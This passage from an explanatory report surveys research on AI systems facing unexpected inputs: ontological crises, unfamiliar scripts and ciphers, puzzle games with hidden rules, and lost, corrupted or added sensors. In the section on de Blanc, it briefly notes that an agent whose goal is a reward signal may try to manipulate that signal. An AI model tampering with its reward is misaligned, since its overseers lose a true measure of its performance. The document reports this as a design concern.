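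The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the old odds should not always stay fixed, and defend a more restricted principle. Suppose, for example, that the doctor had described the second explanation more broadly, as "the patient caught it in the hospital". Mosquitoes from the bowls are a new way for that to happen. With the same figures, the total for the hospital rises from 0.40 to 0.52, overtaking "before admission", which falls to 0.48. The odds between the two broad explanations have changed, although the odds between the original narrow ones have not.

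Whether the doctor has followed the rule therefore depends on how they divided up the old possibilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar lesson from counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Roussos argues that a theory must specify how the set of possibilities changes before it can specify how to extend beliefs to the new set.

Some discoveries should also change old beliefs more thoroughly. In Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), discovering a new consequence can eliminate possibilities that a person had taken seriously. Schipper (2025) shows that a slight lack of confidence in one's original probabilities can be enough to make a person depart from reverse Bayesianism, and proposes a version in which a discovery can lead a person to abandon those probabilities. For an AI system whose model of its surroundings has just failed, abandoning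 old probabilities may be more sensible than scaling them all down by the same factor.

### When old goals lose their meaning

A better model of the world can leave an agent without a usable goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, so its new model may not include them. The agent may now predict the world more accurately but be unable to tell which outcomes it should prefer.

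De Blanc's proposed solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and to value it accordingly. If U gives the value of each old state, and φ gives the probability that a new state n corresponds to an old state o, then the value of the new state is

U_new(n) = Σ φ(o | n) U(o),

with the sum taken over the old states. A computer search looks for a translation in each direction, so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. The two models should agree about the effects of actions and about what the agent will observe.

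The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten searches found a translation that matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other position had a value of 0, so the agent's goal stayed the same.

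The translation would have been less clear-cut for a different goal. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would have given the new second position a value of 1 and the middle position about 0.5. The agent would then have treated the middle as half a success, which its designers may not have intended.

De Blanc also considers defining goals by the agent's inputs, as AIXI does with its reward signal. That avoids the crisis because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about effects in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects that the agent may try to manipulate.

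The translation method also depends on stable inputs. De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensor signals are the same in both models and leaves sensor replacement as an open problem. In the corridor, the signal for "right end" helps the search match the old end to the new one. If an engineer replaced that sensor with one that reported distance in metres, the two models would predict different kinds of signal, and the search could not compare their predictions until someone worked out how the readings corresponded.

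## Unfamiliar languages, scripts and patterns

The third premise is that trained systems are limited in their ability to take in new kinds of input. Language is a good way to test this, because researchers can pick a language that a model almost certainly wasn't trained on, give it a known amount of help and score its translations. The feed stays the same, since everything arrives as text, but an unfamiliar script is a new encoding, and unfamiliar words and grammar are a new convention.

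### How a tokeniser treats a new script

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. "Earthquakes" might become "earth", "quake" and "s". Each token has a number, which selects a vector from a table of learned vectors. The network receives only these vectors, not the letters.

Older models replaced any word they could not assemble from their vocabulary with a single "unknown" symbol. The words for "flood" and "fire" in a script that the vocabulary lacked both became that symbol, so the network could not tell them apart.

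Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *UNKs Everywhere*, measured the problem in multilingual BERT, a language model that Google trained on about a hundred languages. They built a separate vocabulary for each language they tested and counted the entries that multilingual BERT could not build from the pieces in its own vocabulary. These made up 86% of the vocabulary for Amharic, 85% for Divehi and 66% for Tibetan, whose scripts were missing from the model's training data. The share was 2% for Hindi and zero for English. It was still 30% for Sindhi, even though Sindhi uses the Arabic script, which was in the training data, probably because its alphabet has extra letters.

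The model became worse at finding names of people and places in a text as the share of unknown tokens rose, with a correlation of −0.80. Pfeiffer and colleagues improved its performance by giving it a new vocabulary and training new vectors on text in the language. For tokens in both vocabularies, such as numerals, they could start from the old vectors. The improvement came from retraining by developers, which is what a system needs according to the strong version of the concern.

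Most current models fall back on bytes. Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and the usual standard, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per character. A vocabulary that includes all 256 byte values can therefore represent any text. The Amharic word for church, ቤተክርስቲያን, has eight characters of three bytes each, starting with 225, 137 and 164 for ቤ. A tokeniser with no Amharic pieces would turn the word into 24 tokens, while "church" is usually one token.

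The fallback preserves the information but makes it harder to use. A standard network compares each token with all the tokens before it, so a text with ten times as many tokens needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The extra tokens also take up more of the model's limited input space. A byte means little by itself, since 225 also begins characters in Georgian, Burmese and Khmer. The model has to learn what sequences of bytes mean, but its training data may contain few examples of a rare script.

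Byte-level models do not use a learned vocabulary. Google's ByT5, from 2021, reads one byte at a time. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from 2024, groups predictable runs of bytes into larger units to save computation. These designs remove the "unknown" symbol, but a model still has to infer what an unfamiliar word means.

### Learning Kalamang from one book

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) notes that Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has virtually no written texts but a good reference grammar. Machine Translation from One Book uses Kalamang to test whether a model can learn a language from its prompt. The experimenters give the model material from the grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, then ask it to translate new sentences without changing its weights. In the original test, a person who had studied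 the same materials did better than the 2023 models, but may also have learned from the test sentences along the way.

The grammar book has about 500 pages and contains both explanations and over a thousand translated examples, either of which could account for a good score. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two by giving different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that can fit the whole book in its input. They tested it on 100 sentences and scored the translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a correct one.

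| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's examples with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book and 400 more translated sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

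The explanations make up more than four-fifths of the book, but on their own they were less useful than a word list a ninth as long. The whole book scored 0.7 points higher than the annotated examples when translating into Kalamang, and 0.3 points lower than the examples and word pairs when translating into English. Aycock and colleagues concluded that the explanations gave no significant advantage and that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. The 400 additional sentences helped much more, adding about nine points for translation into Kalamang and twelve for translation into English.

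Scores in the thirties are modest. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of research on how models handle descriptions of language, rates translations into English as "almost usable" when they score between 25 and 55.

The result matters for other unfamiliar channels because someone who connects a new instrument usually has a manual for it, but is much less likely to have a thousand readings labeled with their meanings. If models learn mainly from paired examples, a manual may help less than one would hope.

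But grammar has helped in other experiments. In *Can LLMs Help Create Grammar?*, Spencer and Kongborrirak (2024) gave OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini a grammar, written as formal rules, of Moklen, a language of southern Thailand with fewer than a thousand speakers. The model's translations into Moklen improved overall. A compact set of rules may be easier for a model to apply than a book written for linguists.

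### French and Latin in cipher

A model may already know something about any natural language or its relatives. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by enciphering French and Latin. They consistently replaced each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, so plurals and verb endings still followed regular patterns. For half of the French items, they also reversed the order of the letters, which turned suffixes into prefixes, and rewrote the grammar to match. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own cipher and so was in effect a new language.

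Every prompt gave GPT-4o mini the dictionary entries it needed. Some prompts added the translated examples from the relevant passage of a grammar, and others added the passage itself, including its explanations. A translation had to match the correct answer exactly, except for small differences in word order.

The easiest task was making a noun plural in the enciphered language. When the model reasoned step by step, it succeeded 0% of the time with the dictionary alone, 15% with the examples and 66% with the full passage. Across all 14 types of task, the averages were 0%, 1.8% and 9.5%. The averages were higher going into English, the easier direction, at 2.4%, 22.8% and 32.4%.

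The explanations clearly helped, but the benefit shrank quickly as the grammar became more complicated. With the full passage, the model got 31% of phrases right when they combined a plural noun with a masculine adjective, but 3% when the adjective was feminine, which takes one more step because the dictionary lists the masculine form. It got none of the enciphered sentences right when they required French's complex rule for past participles, as in "the crosses that we chose".

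Marmonier and colleagues' result probably differs from the Kalamang result partly because they put the right passage in the prompt, whereas Gemini had to find it in a whole book. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites earlier findings that retrieving the applicable rule is a bottleneck and that models also do poorly with complex rules. In an emergency, there may be nobody to find the right passage for the model.

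These figures also support the weak version of the concern. Given the dictionary entries and the relevant grammar, GPT-4o mini translated up to 94% of enciphered phrases like "the pretty houses" into English, but at most 26% of sentences like "the crosses that we chose". It would have little trouble translating such sentences from ordinary French.

However, GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. Marmonier and colleagues found that stronger models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, could not break the ciphers either, but warned that later models might learn to.

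### Historical ciphers

By autumn 2026, people were using general-purpose models to solve ciphers that had resisted scholars and hobbyists for centuries. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report, describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period.

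The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that Church supplied one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs that different specialists normally do. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked the solution. Tomokiyo told AFP in October that since mid-September people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on the list.

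Nobody had trained GPT-6 Astra on this letter's code, but it worked the code out from the letter itself. This is strong evidence that a trained system can read an unfamiliar encoding without retraining.

The task was easier than reading an unknown signal during a failure, for several reasons. The original message was in French, and the model's training data presumably included plenty of French military correspondence. A codebreaker can also tell when a long solution is right, because a wrong key produces gibberish. The work wasn't urgent either, since six more hours made no difference after 217 years. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to draw on for them.

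Decipherments of short messages are harder to check because more than one key may produce readable text. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and commented that AI is good at tasks with a lot of searching and testing. The cipher is only two lines long, and one reader replied with a link to a purported refutation. An operator who has to act on a decoded warning can't leave such a dispute open the way a historian can.

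### Games with undisclosed rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 to test how well AI agents learn in unfamiliar surroundings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that at each step an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each with one of 16 colour numbers, and a list of permitted actions. It gets no rules, list of objects or stated goal, so it has to experiment to find out what the colours represent and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people took on their first attempt. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

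The best score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games was 0.51% in March. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a new best of 7.78% in early July, and ARC Prize's list of results shows 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up to track the game and plan moves.

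Much of the jump depended on memory. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. A second set-up also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses it when it grows too long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores of three newer models. The table compares these with the models' higher scores, taken from Faisal and ARC Prize's list of results.

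| Model | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had found the same effect with the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that preserve and condense the model's reasoning. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that the official set-up had discarded the reasoning after each action. Without its earlier reasoning, an agent has to work out the game again at every move.

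Smaller and cheaper models still do badly. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. A vehicle without a connection to a data centre might have to rely on a model of about that size. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition using a compressed open model. The agent ran on one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. It tried short batches of actions and saved what it learned in files.

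Each game introduces a new convention in a familiar encoding. The agent always receives the same kind of grid, which contains what it needs to win. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. A mistake in a game usually leads to a few extra moves, whereas the same experiment beside Langley's volcanic vent could lead to the loss of the vehicle.

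### Learning in one conversation and lasting learning

GPT-6 Astra learned each game, and Gemini learned its Kalamang, without any change to the model's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning because what the model has learned is only in its context, the text it is currently processing. The model retains none of it after the conversation ends. Translating 1,000 sentences in separate conversations, with the whole book in each prompt, would mean processing the book's 99,600 tokens 1,000 times, or about 100 million tokens.

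Frieder's agent saves confirmed rules, hypotheses it has ruled out and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when its context fills up and it has to start a new one. An agent could use the same method to learn a signal and pass the explanation to others, but it could also pass on a mistake if it recorded a false rule as confirmed.

Training changes a model's weights, so the model keeps what it learns in every later conversation. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on about 1,200 translated sentences from the Kalamang book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini given the whole book in its prompt. *SIEVE* (2026) describes a method for training a model's weights on written material, with the Kalamang book as one of its test cases. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) instead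 trains a model to make better use of the dictionaries, grammars and examples in its prompt. The model retains that skill, while the knowledge of a particular language stays in the context.

Training can also narrow what a model does well. Marmonier and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on worked examples of enciphered French. Its average accuracy in translating into the enciphered languages rose from 9.5% to 62.9%, with new ciphers each time. But the gain was confined to French grammar. The training had left out enciphered Latin, and the model's accuracy stayed close to zero when translating into it and fell from about 10% to 1.3% when translating from it into English.

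In-context learning may be enough for a single incident. An agent that works out a new alarm signal in time to shut a valve has succeeded, even if it forgets the signal the next day. If the same alarm sounds a month later, the agent will have to work out the signal again unless it saved a note or its developers retrained it.

### Noticing that there is a message

In the language tests, someone has already told the model that there is something to decode. The Kalamang prompt is a request for a translation, and Church gave GPT-6 Astra a scan of a coded letter. ARC-AGI-3 is more like a real failure because the agent has to discover the goal, but the grid is still obviously the thing to study.

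Suppose an agent runs a pumping station and reads thousands of log lines a day. A contractor installs a pressure sensor that reports faults in the manufacturer's own code. The agent might be able to decode a fault report in minutes if an engineer pointed to it. Without that prompt, the report looks like the corrupted lines the agent has learned to skip.

The agent can't put as much effort into every odd line as GPT-6 Astra put into Napoleon's cipher. If one in 10,000 unreadable lines were a real message and each line took six hours to examine, finding one message would take 60,000 hours on average, or nearly seven years of continuous work. A practical system needs a quick way to pick out lines worth examining, such as those that come from a new device or began just before the pressure changed.

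One advantage of the old "unknown" symbol was that ordinary software could count its occurrences and flag any text that was full of them. With byte fallback, an unfamiliar script passes through as valid tokens, so developers have to build a separate check.

To test whether an agent notices a warning in an unfamiliar form, researchers could place a useful one among routine input without mentioning it, then record whether the agent acts on it. Repeating the test with the warning in plain English would show how much of any failure was due to the unfamiliar form. The translation scores, solved ciphers and game results all measure what happens after an agent has noticed the input.

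## Lost, changed and added sensors

The models received Kalamang, the ciphers and the puzzle games through input channels they already had. A robot or a vehicle can also lose a sensor, get false readings from a damaged one, or gain a new one after training. According to the third premise, gaining a sensor should be the hardest case. Some people have learned to use a sense they did not have before, so they are an obvious place to look for a counterexample.

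### Seeing through the skin

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a chair that let blind people feel a camera's image on their backs. They described it in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969). According to the text quoted in Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*, it was a dental chair with 400 vibrating tips, spaced 12 millimetres apart in a 20-by-20 grid. Electronics converted the television camera's picture into a pattern of vibration. Researchers call this sensory substitution, because one sense takes the place of another.

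According to *Sensory Substitution Systems Using the Skin for the Input to the Brain*, blind users learned within a few hours to identify geometric shapes, photographs of faces and words in block letters. Eagleman and Perrotta (2023), in *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, describe slower progress, in which users improved over days of training and only the more advanced ones recognised faces. The image was coarse. Even a later device with electrodes on the tongue gives an acuity of about 20/800, so its user sees at 20 feet roughly what a person with normal sight sees at 800.

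People improved with practice when the camera stood still and experimenters passed objects in front of it, but they did better when they could aim the camera themselves. *The Sound of Vision Project* adds that users came to feel the objects as out in the room, rather than on the chair, only if they had trained actively. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, connects this with Held and Hein's experiment on cats, in which only the cat whose own movements controlled what it saw learned to recognise the edge of a drop.

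A plausible reason is that movement helps a learner work out what a signal means. Someone who turns the camera to the left and feels the pattern slide to the right can tell that turning it caused the change. If the camera is fixed, the same sliding pattern could have several causes.

Some devices need hardly any practice. Eagleman and Perrotta, whose affiliations include Neosensory, a maker of vibrating wristbands, describe a blind man who wore a vest connected to lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The vest vibrated to indicate obstacles, people and the direction of his destination, and he could immediately use it to walk around an office. The trial was unpublished and involved only one person. The vest's software did most of the interpretation, so he had little to learn.

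Sensory substitution shows that a general learner can use evidence from a new kind of sensor. In all these cases, though, engineers had built a converter, and the users knew what it was for and could practise safely. Their brains also kept changing as they practised, whereas the weights of most deployed networks stay fixed.

### A touch sensor unplugged during a task

The simplest change for a machine is losing a sensor it knows. In *RAPID*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) built a robot gripper with cameras and touch sensors that plug in by USB. Operating systems already register when a USB device connects or disconnects. RAPID uses these events to keep a list of the known sensors that are present, and updates the list 500 times a second.

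When a sensor is absent, the software replaces its readings with zeros and gives the network that controls the gripper a list of which sensors are present. Without the list, the zeros could be mistaken for real readings, just as a failed radar can look like one detecting nothing. To train the network to work with a missing sensor, Yin and colleagues hid each of its two inputs, a wrist camera and a touch sensor, 30% of the time, but never both at once.

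They then gave the robot two blocks that looked identical to the camera, one with triangles on its sides and the other with hexagons. The robot had to tell them apart by touch and put each in its own place. The table gives the share of correct placements in 25 trials per condition. For comparison, Yin and colleagues ran the same network with a fixed configuration file instead of the live list.

| Touch sensor | Live list | Fixed file |
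|---|---|---|
| Connected throughout | 92% | 92% |
| Absent from the start | 52% | 52% |
| Unplugged during the task | 56% | Crash |
| Unplugged, then plugged back in | 84% | Crash |

Without touch, the robot did little better than guessing between the two blocks, which would succeed about half the time. It kept moving, which Yin and colleagues count as graceful degradation, but it had lost the ability the task required. If the task were sorting medicines, a robot that kept guessing might be worse than one that crashed.

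Performance mostly recovered after the sensor was reconnected. The gap between 92% and 84% is only two trials out of 25. The data stream typically resumed within two seconds of reconnection.

However, the network had already trained with the returning sensor. RAPID checks each device against a register, and a person has to write the entry for any new type. If someone plugged in a thermometer, the software would not start a feed for it, and the network would have no input for temperature. Similarly, Ingenuity's engineers already understood the sensor that replaced its failed inclinometer.

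### Rejecting a corrupted sensor

A damaged sensor may stay connected and deliver false readings, so a list of connected devices won't reveal the fault. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) detects such readings with a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next.

At each step, the world model has a summary *h* of what has happened so far. From *h* alone it predicts a probability distribution *p* over its next internal state *z*. When the new reading *x* arrives, the model computes a second distribution, *q*, that takes the reading into account. Surprise is the distance between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

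surprise = KL[ *q*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*) ] = Σ *q* log₂(*q* / *p*).

Suppose a car's world model assigns a 90% probability to a clear road and 10% to a blocked one. If a camera frame changes these to 80% and 20%, the surprise is 0.06 bits. If a frame full of glare changes them to 5% and 95%, the surprise is about 2.9 bits.

When some of an agent's sensors give abnormally surprising readings, the method looks for the set of sensors that gives the least surprise and ignores the rest. With many sensors, trying every combination would take too long, so the practical version uses a faster search that usually does about as well. The agent also trains with some sensors hidden at random, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising.

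An agent with one camera has no other sensor to switch to, so the method uses a different score, the world model's error in reconstructing the camera's image. If the error is more than five standard deviations from its average in normal conditions, the agent rejects the image and acts on its own prediction, which gradually drifts from reality. When an image passes the test again, the agent realigns its internal state with that image.

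Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method in two simulators, one of them the driving simulator CARLA. They added glare, random noise, delays and other faults without telling the agent. As more sensors failed, up to five in CARLA, the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the agent that could reject sensors lost much less. Delayed readings hurt every method. With a single camera, the method scored highest under every type of noise in a four-lane driving task.

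They also applied the idea to Cosmos, a model that generates video predictions. With 75% of the input frames corrupted, rejection raised an overall quality score from 0.755 to 0.810.

These are good results for faults that nobody described to the agent in advance. But in every test with several sensors, at least one sensor stayed clean. The method depends on that, because it has to find a set of readings that still makes sense.

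### When the surprising reading is correct

A surprising reading can be a reason to ignore a sensor, if the sensor is broken, or to pay attention to it, if something unexpected has happened. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system cannot know which parts of its input are noise and which are information it should act on. They also cite earlier work, by several of the same people, that used a world model's surprise to detect real novelty.

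In the home-automation system, a rule that keeps the set of sensors with the least surprising readings would drop the carbon monoxide detector on the night of a leak, even though it is the only sensor detecting the danger.

Such a rule can be right most of the time and still be bad. Suppose a leak occurs on one night in 10,000 and the detector gives a false high reading on one night in 1,000. About one high reading in eleven then comes from a real leak. A program that discarded every high reading would be correct ten times out of eleven but miss every leak.

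Something like this happened on Air France 447, when the computers rejected the airflow-angle readings and the stall warning stopped.

As a partial remedy, engineers can include in the search for the best set of sensors a list of required ones, such as a gas detector, that the agent may not drop. This works only if someone understood beforehand that the sensor matters, and no one has that foresight about an unanticipated channel.

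An agent can also act to check whether a sensor works. If opening a window makes the gas reading fall, the detector is probably working, since a broken one would probably show no change. This takes time, and Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test it. Their method is meant to keep the agent's behaviour predictable for long enough to do something cautious, such as pull over. That is reasonable for a car with a dirty camera, but it would not help a household that has no other sign of the gas.

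### Inputs in a new order

Older work dealt with a different kind of change, in which familiar signals arrive through the wrong input channels. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) started from sensory substitution and asked whether an artificial system could adapt to such a change quickly and without retraining.

An ordinary network learns that its first input is, for example, the position of a cart and its second the speed. If someone swaps them, it treats speed as position. Tang and Ha instead sent each input to its own copy of the same small network. Each copy sees one stream of numbers and the agent's previous actions, but does not know which sensor the numbers come from. An attention mechanism then combines the messages from all the copies in a weighted sum. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so for any reordering *s* of the inputs *x*,

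*f*(*x*[*s*]) = *f*(*x*).

The previous actions help each copy identify its signal. If one number rises immediately after a push to the right, it is more likely to be a speed than a position. Bach-y-Rita's users got the same kind of evidence from aiming the camera.

Tang and Ha tested the design on a harder version of the cart-pole problem, in which the pole has to swing up before it can balance. They averaged the scores over 1,000 episodes.

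| Inputs | Ordinary network | Tang and Ha |
|---|---|---|
| The usual five | 593 | 472 |
| The usual five, shuffled | 38 | 471 |
| Ten: each one twice | 593 (trained on ten) | 471 |
| Ten: the usual five and five of noise | 137 (trained on ten) | 461 |

Shuffling the inputs ruined the ordinary network's performance but did not affect the other network's. The other network scored lower under normal conditions, because each copy needs some time at the start of an episode to identify its input.

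The noise result is the closest the experiment comes to an added sensor. Tang and Ha's agent accepted five noise inputs that were absent in training and was not distracted by them. But noise contains nothing useful, so the right response was to ignore it. In separate tests with images, an agent trained on a small fraction of the screen did better when it received more of the screen, but the additional patches were a familiar kind of input. Neither test included a new kind of signal with information that the old inputs lacked.

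### Adding an encoder to a language model

Engineers can add a new modality to a language model without retraining the whole model. The model's network receives text as vectors, one for each token, and it can process vectors of the same length from another component in the same way.

This usually takes two components. An encoder, which is a network trained on the new kind of data, turns a raw input *x* into a list of numbers that captures its main features. A projector, which is a much smaller network, converts that list into vectors of the size the language model accepts:

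*v* = proj(enc(*x*)).

The encoder and the language model can stay frozen, so only the projector needs training. It normally learns from many pairs of an input and a description, such as a motion-sensor recording and the words "a person walking upstairs".

İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, reduced the number of pairs needed. They first trained one projector on images, audio and video. They then trained a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, to correct the projector using a few pairs from a given modality. For a new modality, the hypernetwork produces an initial correction from the available pairs, and ordinary training on the same pairs refines it.

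Three modalities are too few for the hypernetwork to learn a general skill, so İnce and colleagues created artificial ones by randomly rotating and reflecting the encoders' outputs. A rotation changes every number in an output but keeps the distances between examples, so similar recordings remain similar. This makes it harder for the hypernetwork to memorise what particular numbers mean, so it has to rely on the examples.

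İnce and colleagues tested the method on modalities they had left out of this training. Satellite photographs and pictures of galaxies are unusual images, which they class as a change of domain within a familiar input space. Motion-sensor readings and molecular graphs come from new input spaces, like the reading *z*, which comes from a space outside *X*.

The method helped in both groups. In the paper's headline comparison, a projector trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs, 64 times as many, to match the method's result with 32. The strongest alternative took the projector trained on images, audio and video and continued training it on the new modality. For molecules, this alternative needed 512 pairs to match the method's result with 32, but it outperformed the method when about 10,000 pairs were available. For motion sensors, it needed about 16 times as many pairs to match the method's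 result with 128.

This is direct evidence against a strict reading of the third premise. A language model whose own weights never changed could describe data from a kind of sensor not included in its training. However, the scores measure how closely the descriptions match the wording of reference texts, so a description can score well while getting the important word wrong.

A larger obstacle is that the method requires a ready-made encoder, and İnce and colleagues note that some modalities may not have enough raw data to train one. Phones contain motion sensors, so motion data are plentiful, but a chemical probe designed for one underwater vehicle would have no ready-made encoder.

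Even 32 labelled examples may be hard to get for a rare failure. In the factory where 10% of inspections find a fault, 32 vibration recordings would include about three from faulty machines. If the failure has never happened, there is no recording of it to label. The model would have to recognise it using recordings of healthy machines and its general knowledge.

Software can write out a single carbon monoxide reading as text, so a sensor of this kind doesn't need an encoder. Encoders matter for dense signals such as vibration, where a second of data may contain thousands of readings and the meaning lies in their pattern.

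### Robots that relearn their bodies

A damaged body also changes what a robot's signals mean. If a leg breaks, the same motor command produces a different movement, and readings that used to indicate a normal step now indicate a fall. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson showed in 2006 that a robot could work out such a change for itself. Their four-legged machine moved, recorded its sensor readings, and searched for a model of its own body that explained the results. It then used that model to find a way of walking. When they removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found another gait.

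In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that built up a large collection of ways to walk before use. After it was damaged, it tried promising ones, without diagnosing the damage, until one worked, usually in less than two minutes. In 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson reported that a robot could learn a simulation of its body from brief video of its own movements and use the simulation to detect damage and recover.

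*AnyMorph* (Trabucco, Phielipp and Berseth, 2022) trained one network to control up to 32 simulated bodies, including walkers and humanoids with different limbs. Without further training, the network scored 16% better overall than the best earlier method on bodies it had not trained with. It also coped better when noise replaced some of its sensor readings, possibly because it had learned to ignore most sensors.

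*AnyMorph* still needs a label for every sensor and motor. It learns what each label means during training, so a new kind of sensor would have a label with no learned meaning. Trabucco and colleagues suggested that a later system might infer the labels from the robot's own experience.

These robots discovered new facts, such as a missing leg, through the sensors they still had, and none received a new kind of sensor. A missing leg affects almost everything a walking robot does, so the existing readings contain plenty of evidence of it. The same approach would not reveal a gas that affects none of the robot's readings. It might help a robot identify a new sensor, though, because the robot can learn something about where readings come from by moving and watching which ones change.

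### A language model in a humanoid body

General language models can now control a body that nobody specifically trained them to use. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested several of them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It could keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

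GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. All the models did badly at handling loose or awkward objects. Across 90 attempts, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

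Five practice episodes are very few for learning to use a new body, so the result is good evidence that a model can adapt to unfamiliar motors with notes and code alone, as Frieder's agent did with unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence about new sensors, because the head camera provides ordinary images, which these models can already interpret.

How a model is connected to a robot also makes a large difference. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. How well a model can operate a new machine therefore depends partly on what engineers have already built.

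RoboColiseum, another simulated test, included experiments that withheld information from the robot. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that removing depth data reduced the success rate on instruction-following tasks from 90% to 80%. Removing feedback about how far each movement had missed its target caused the same drop and raised the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes, because the robot needed about twice as many planning decisions.

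In a smaller test with four arrangements of blocks, the robot succeeded at all four when it had a record of its earlier actions, but at only two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to put it down.

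## From noticing a change to recovering from it

The robot that kept repeating its failed attempt to put down a block received evidence that its plan was not working but did not change it. According to the fourth premise, recovery requires turning such evidence into a diagnosis and a new plan. Researchers have tested these steps mostly on agents whose usual strategy has just stopped working.

### Monitoring, diagnosis and repair

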